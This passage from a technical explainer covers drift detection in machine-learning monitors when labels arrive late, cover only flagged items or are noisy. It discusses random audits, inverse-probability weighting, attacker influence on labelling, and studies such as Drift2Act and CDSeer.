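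Even when labels arrived without delay, the first alarm was partly luck, because precision recovered at the next step and the monitor raised alarms continuously only from step 10.

*Concept drift detection in delayed and partially labeled data streams* (Alencar, Cassales and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 detectors on artificial streams of 100,000 items with four drifts each. In one set of tests, labels arrived 10,000 items late. On the MIXED stream, five detectors, including DDM and ADWIN, typically raised exactly four alarms, with average delays between 9,948 and 10,080 items. Nearly all of this delay came from the late labels. ADWIN needed only about 32 more items once labels from after the change began to arrive.

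Some detectors in this test look much faster than they were. ECDD had an average delay of 13 items, but no label from after a change could have arrived that soon, and ECDD raised about 120 alarms for four drifts. The published average also seems to divide the total delay by the number of alarms instead of the number of drifts, which makes detectors with many false alarms look faster.

In another set of tests, 99% of the labels never arrived. On one stream, 11 of the 16 detectors typically missed all four drifts. On MIXED, DDM typically found all four, but its alarm count was about 380. The survey's conclusion that DDM had a high false-alarm rate is doubtful, because DDM restarts after each alarm and needs at least 30 labelled items before the next one, so 1,000 labels could produce only about 33 alarms. If the experiment counted each alarm again at every unlabelled item until the next label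 arrived, four alarms would give a count of about 400.

STUDD and another detector do not need true labels, so they avoid the wait for them, but they missed most of the drifts in both sets of tests.

### When analysts check only suspicious items

The waiting-time formula does not apply if the classifier decides which items get a label. Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2017), in *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, describe how this happens at a payment company. Labels come from three sources:

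- Each day, a classifier ranks the payments by their risk of fraud, and investigators call the cardholders behind the k riskiest. They usually label the other recent payments from the same cards too.
- Some cardholders dispute payments they did not make. How soon they do this depends on how often they check their statements.
- After a fixed period, such as a month, the company counts every undisputed payment as genuine.

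The investigators' labels are recent but cover few payments, nearly all from suspicious cards. The paper calls the difference between this sample and the full stream of payments "sample selection bias". The other labels cover almost all payments but are out of date.

The login example shows how this bias can hide drift. Suppose analysts check only the connections the detector flags, which are those at medium speed or faster, and a quarter of the attacks then slow down.

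| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All attacks | 20 slow, 100 medium, 60 fast, 20 very fast | 70 slow, 70 medium, 40 fast, 20 very fast |
| Attacks that analysts check | 100 medium, 60 fast, 20 very fast | 70 medium, 40 fast, 20 very fast |
| True recall | 90% | 65% |
| Recall among checked connections | 100% | 100% |

With labels for every attack, Pearson's statistic for the attack class was 141, far above its threshold of 7.8. For the checked attacks it is 2.5, below the threshold of 6.0, so the monitor raises no alarm. The missed attacks never enter the statistics, so the security team cannot estimate recall either. The team sees only that confirmed attacks have fallen from 180 to 130, and may take this as good news.

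Selective labelling can also cause false alarms. If staff shortages lead the team to check only fast and very fast connections, medium-speed attacks disappear from the labelled data. A class-conditional monitor would then wrongly detect that attacks have become faster. Retraining the detector can have the same effect if the new version flags different connections. With complete labels, a class-conditional monitor does not depend on the classifier, but it does when the classifier's output determines which connections analysts check.

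The fraud system retrains its classifier every day, so the selection rule can change daily. In an earlier paper, also titled *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2015) compared pooling the two kinds of label with training a separate classifier on each and combining the outputs. Using separate classifiers made the alerts substantially more precise, which the authors attribute to a faster reaction to drift. A drift monitor could also keep the two kinds of label separate, with reference data for each source. This would prevent false alarms caused by changes in the mix of sources, but neither source would provide prompt labels for the frauds that investigators miss.

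### Random audits and weighting

The simplest way to find missed attacks is to check some connections at random, whatever the detector predicts. Before the slowdown, 20 of every 800 unflagged connections (700 very slow and 100 slow) are attacks, so a random check of 400 of them finds about 10. Afterwards, 70 of every 850 are attacks, and a check of the same size finds about 33. The team can then estimate recall and test whether attacks have changed.

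Random audits need many labels to find enough members of a rare class. Collecting 40 members of a class with a 1% share takes about 4,000 labels. For a fraud team that can make only 100 calls a day, each random call also replaces a call about a suspicious payment. If one payment in 500 is fraudulent, a team that made all 100 calls at random would find a fraud only about once every five days.

Sampling by predicted class finds more members of a rare class for the same number of labels. Suppose 100 of a day's 10,000 connections are port scans, and the detector flags 90 of them along with 10 other connections. Analysts with time for 200 checks a day could label all 100 flagged connections and 100 of the other 9,900. They would collect 40 port scans in less than half a day, whereas checking 200 random connections a day would take about 20 days.

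Nearly all of these would be port scans that the detector already recognises. The analysts would find a port scan that the detector missed only about once every ten days, although such scans make up a tenth of the class.

Inverse-probability weighting corrects for this. It weights each labelled item by 1 divided by its chance of being chosen, so a flagged connection gets a weight of 1 and an unflagged one gets 99. Over ten days, the analysts label about 900 flagged port scans and one that was not flagged. The weighted total is 900 + 99 = 999, close to the true total of 1,000.

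Weighting makes the estimate noisier. A common measure of the information in a weighted sample is its effective size, which is the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here that is 999² / (900 + 99²), or about 93. The 901 labelled port scans are therefore about as informative as 93 from a random audit, which is still more than the 20 that a random audit with the same 2,000 labels would have found. The recall estimate also depends heavily on how many missed port scans the analysts happen to find in those ten days. It will be 100% if they find none and 82% if they find two.

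Weighting works only if every item has some chance of getting a label and the operators know that chance. It cannot correct data from a team that never checks unflagged connections. CDM's published thresholds hold only when every labelled item counts equally, so operators who use weighting would have to find new thresholds by simulation.

Dolin and colleagues point to methods for choosing which items to label when testing whether two samples differ. These methods make the test more sensitive for a given number of labels and keep its false-alarm rate valid. Choosing the items that the classifier is least sure about does not guarantee a valid false-alarm rate, and would miss new attacks that the classifier confidently labels as normal.

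### Wrong labels and new labelling rules

A small error rate in a large class can badly contaminate a rare one. If 100 of 10,000 connections are port scans, and analysts label all of them correctly but also label 1% of the others as port scans, 99 of the 199 labelled port scans will be something else.

If the analysts have always made this mistake, the reference data contain the same errors and the monitor raises no false alarm, though real changes become harder to detect. If a new analyst starts making it, half of the labelled class suddenly looks different. The errors barely affect the other classes, so the result looks just like drift in port scans.

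A deliberate change of policy can have a similar effect. In the login example, suppose analysts start to count 40 of the 80 slow normal connections as attacks, but still count the 700 very slow ones as normal. Slow connections labelled as attacks then rise from 20 to 60. Pearson's statistic stays at zero for all traffic together, because the traffic itself has not changed, but it rises to about 60 for attacks and 19 for normal traffic, well above the thresholds of 7.8 and 6.0.

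This pattern is a useful clue because the overall inputs usually change when attackers change their behaviour. But it does not show whether the new labels are right, because a company that forbids remote logins also produces it. To check whether the labelling has changed, the team could mix some old connections with new ones and have analysts relabel them without knowing their dates. If the old connections get different labels this time, the analysts have changed their standards.

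Uneven delays can also cause false alarms. In the fraud system, recent confirmed frauds include many that cardholders noticed quickly, such as large payments, but not those that cardholders will notice later. If the reference data contain both kinds, frauds will seem to have become larger. Operators can avoid this by adding every payment to the monitor at the same age, but they then have to accept the longest delay for all payments. Some errors would remain, because the company labels unreported frauds as genuine payments.

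### Attackers who influence the labels

Attackers can exploit selective labelling without tampering with any labels. A fraudster whose payments are not ranked among the k riskiest avoids the investigators, and may go unnoticed if the cardholder does not check the statement. Fraudsters could also make many small, suspicious payments to use up the investigators' time. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues note that investigators may ignore further alerts when too many are false.

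Attackers can delay detection of a new method by continuing to use the old one. Suppose they start sending port scans of a new kind, along with an equal number of the old kind. The mean of the labelled class then moves only half as far as it would if all the scans were new, so a monitor of the mean needs four times as many port scans to detect the change. But there are also twice as many port scans to label in any given period, so detection takes twice as long rather than four times as long.

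When users supply the labels, attackers can submit false ones. Someone who has taken over an employee's account could confirm that a suspicious login was legitimate, which would put an attack in the normal class. The normal class is so large that a few such items would hardly change it, while the attack class would lose the items that show the new attack method.

These examples show what is possible, but they do not measure how well real monitors would cope. Neither Stucchi and colleagues nor Korycki and Krawczyk included this kind of attacker in their tests of class-conditional monitors. Because attackers cannot predict which items analysts will check, random audits offer some protection, as long as the analysts do not rely on the account holder's word.

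### Buying labels when the inputs change

Operators can use an input monitor to decide when to collect labels, as in MD3, which requests them only after an alarm. Suppose analysts normally label 2% of connections and increase this to 10% after an input alarm. Collecting 40 labelled port scans then takes four days instead of 20. It still takes about 4,000 labels, so the saving comes from labelling fewer connections while nothing seems to be changing.

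This method requests labels only after the input monitor detects a change. A swap or relabelling that leaves the inputs unchanged would never trigger a request, so operators also need a steady supply of randomly chosen labels.

Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026), in *Drift-to-Action Controllers*, built a system called Drift2Act that combines the two kinds of evidence:

1. It compares recent inputs with reference data, using MMD and the model's average uncertainty. It also checks the model's calibration when labels are available.
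2. It uses these signals to estimate the probability of no drift, of a change in the inputs, of a change in p(y|x), and of a change in one subgroup.
3. It buys labels for randomly chosen recent items, and buys more when drift seems likely.
4. It uses the labels to calculate an anytime-valid upper limit for the current error rate.
5. If the limit is at most 20%, the system carries on with cheap corrections. If it is higher, the system passes cases to people and prepares to retrain the model or restore an older version.

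The researchers tested the system with and without the label check, which they call a certificate. They used medical images from different hospitals (Camelyon17), pictures in different styles (DomainNet) and an artificial stream. Labels arrived 50 steps late. A violation means the system breached the safety limit.

| Data | Label check? | Cost | Violations | Detection delay | Recovery time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
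| Camelyon17 | no | 18.7 | 7 | 19 | 98 |
| Camelyon17 | yes | 24.6 | 0 | 20 | 62 |
| DomainNet | no | 22.5 | 11 | 23 | 141 |
| DomainNet | yes | 29.8 | 1 | 24 | 88 |
| Artificial | no | 16.8 | 8 | 14 | 84 |
| Artificial | yes | 21.2 | 0 | 15 | 58 |

The label check raised costs by 26% to 32% and shortened recovery by 31% to 38%. The labels helped the system choose a better response, but they did not speed up detection. The system detected drift after 15 to 24 steps, before any label from after the change could have arrived, so the first warning must have come from the unlabelled signals.

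The 20% limit applies to overall error, which a class with a 1% share can raise by at most one percentage point. Lamaakal and colleagues allow for random sampling within chosen groups, which could provide a limit for each class, but this takes many labels. With 100 labels, a standard 95% limit (from Hoeffding's inequality) is 12 percentage points above the observed error rate, and an anytime-valid limit is higher. Random sampling takes about 10,000 labels to find 100 members of a class with a 1% share. At the paper's prices, those labels cost as much as retraining the model about 40 times.

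### Proxy labels

Another option is to replace the true label with a proxy that arrives sooner or costs less. For medicine, Dolin and colleagues mention billing codes, laboratory results and earlier outcomes, such as hospital readmission within 30 days in place of an outcome at 90 days. That last proxy would reduce L by 60 days.

Proxies for the true labels can be noisy and can become less reliable over time. If a hospital changes its billing rules, for example, a monitor that uses billing codes as labels may report drift in a disease that has not changed.

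A classifier's own predictions are the easiest proxy for labels to obtain, but they have the weaknesses already described for sorting by predicted class. *Partially Supervised Classification for Early Concept Drift Detection* (Fuccellaro, Simon and Zemmari, 2022) describes one such detector, which found 44% of harmful drifts and raised alarms for 29% of harmless ones.

In *Time to Retrain?*, Pham, Premkumar and colleagues (2024) use a second model to supply the proxy labels. Their method, CDSeer, groups the latest 1,000 items into clusters and asks an expert to label one item from each. It keeps the 15 newest expert labels, spreads them to nearby unlabelled items, and trains an "inspector" model on the result. A Page–Hinkley test raises an alarm when the inspector and the deployed classifier disagree more often than before.

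The researchers compared CDSeer with a Page–Hinkley test that had every true label and with ECHO, an earlier method that selects examples for labelling based on its classifier's confidence. The table covers three data sets with two known drifts each. The router data come from a telecommunications company, and the other two sets are artificial.

| Data | CDSeer: precision / recall | CDSeer: labels used | ECHO: precision / recall | ECHO: labels used | All labels: precision / recall |
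|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Router | 71% / 100% | 0.6% | 14% / 100% | 48% | 100% / 50% |
| SEA | 62% / 80% | 0.6% | 50% / 50% | 100% | 100% / 100% |
| Sine | 48% / 80% | 0.6% | 100% / 50% | 0.03% | 100% / 50% |

CDSeer found most of the drifts with very few labels, but between 29% and 52% of its alarms were false. Each data set had only two drifts, so the differences in recall are weak evidence. On three real data sets without known drifts, the researchers treated the alarms of a fully labelled detector as correct. Measured against those alarms, CDSeer's precision was between 15% and 30%, and its recall was between 36% and 80%.

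CDSeer is poorly suited to detecting drift in a rare class. It monitors overall disagreement, which dilutes a change in one class just as overall error does. Its memory also holds only 15 labelled items, and the inspector cannot learn to recognise a class that is missing from them. A random sample of 15 would have an 86% chance of missing a class with a 1% share. Clustering may improve those odds if the class forms a group of its own.
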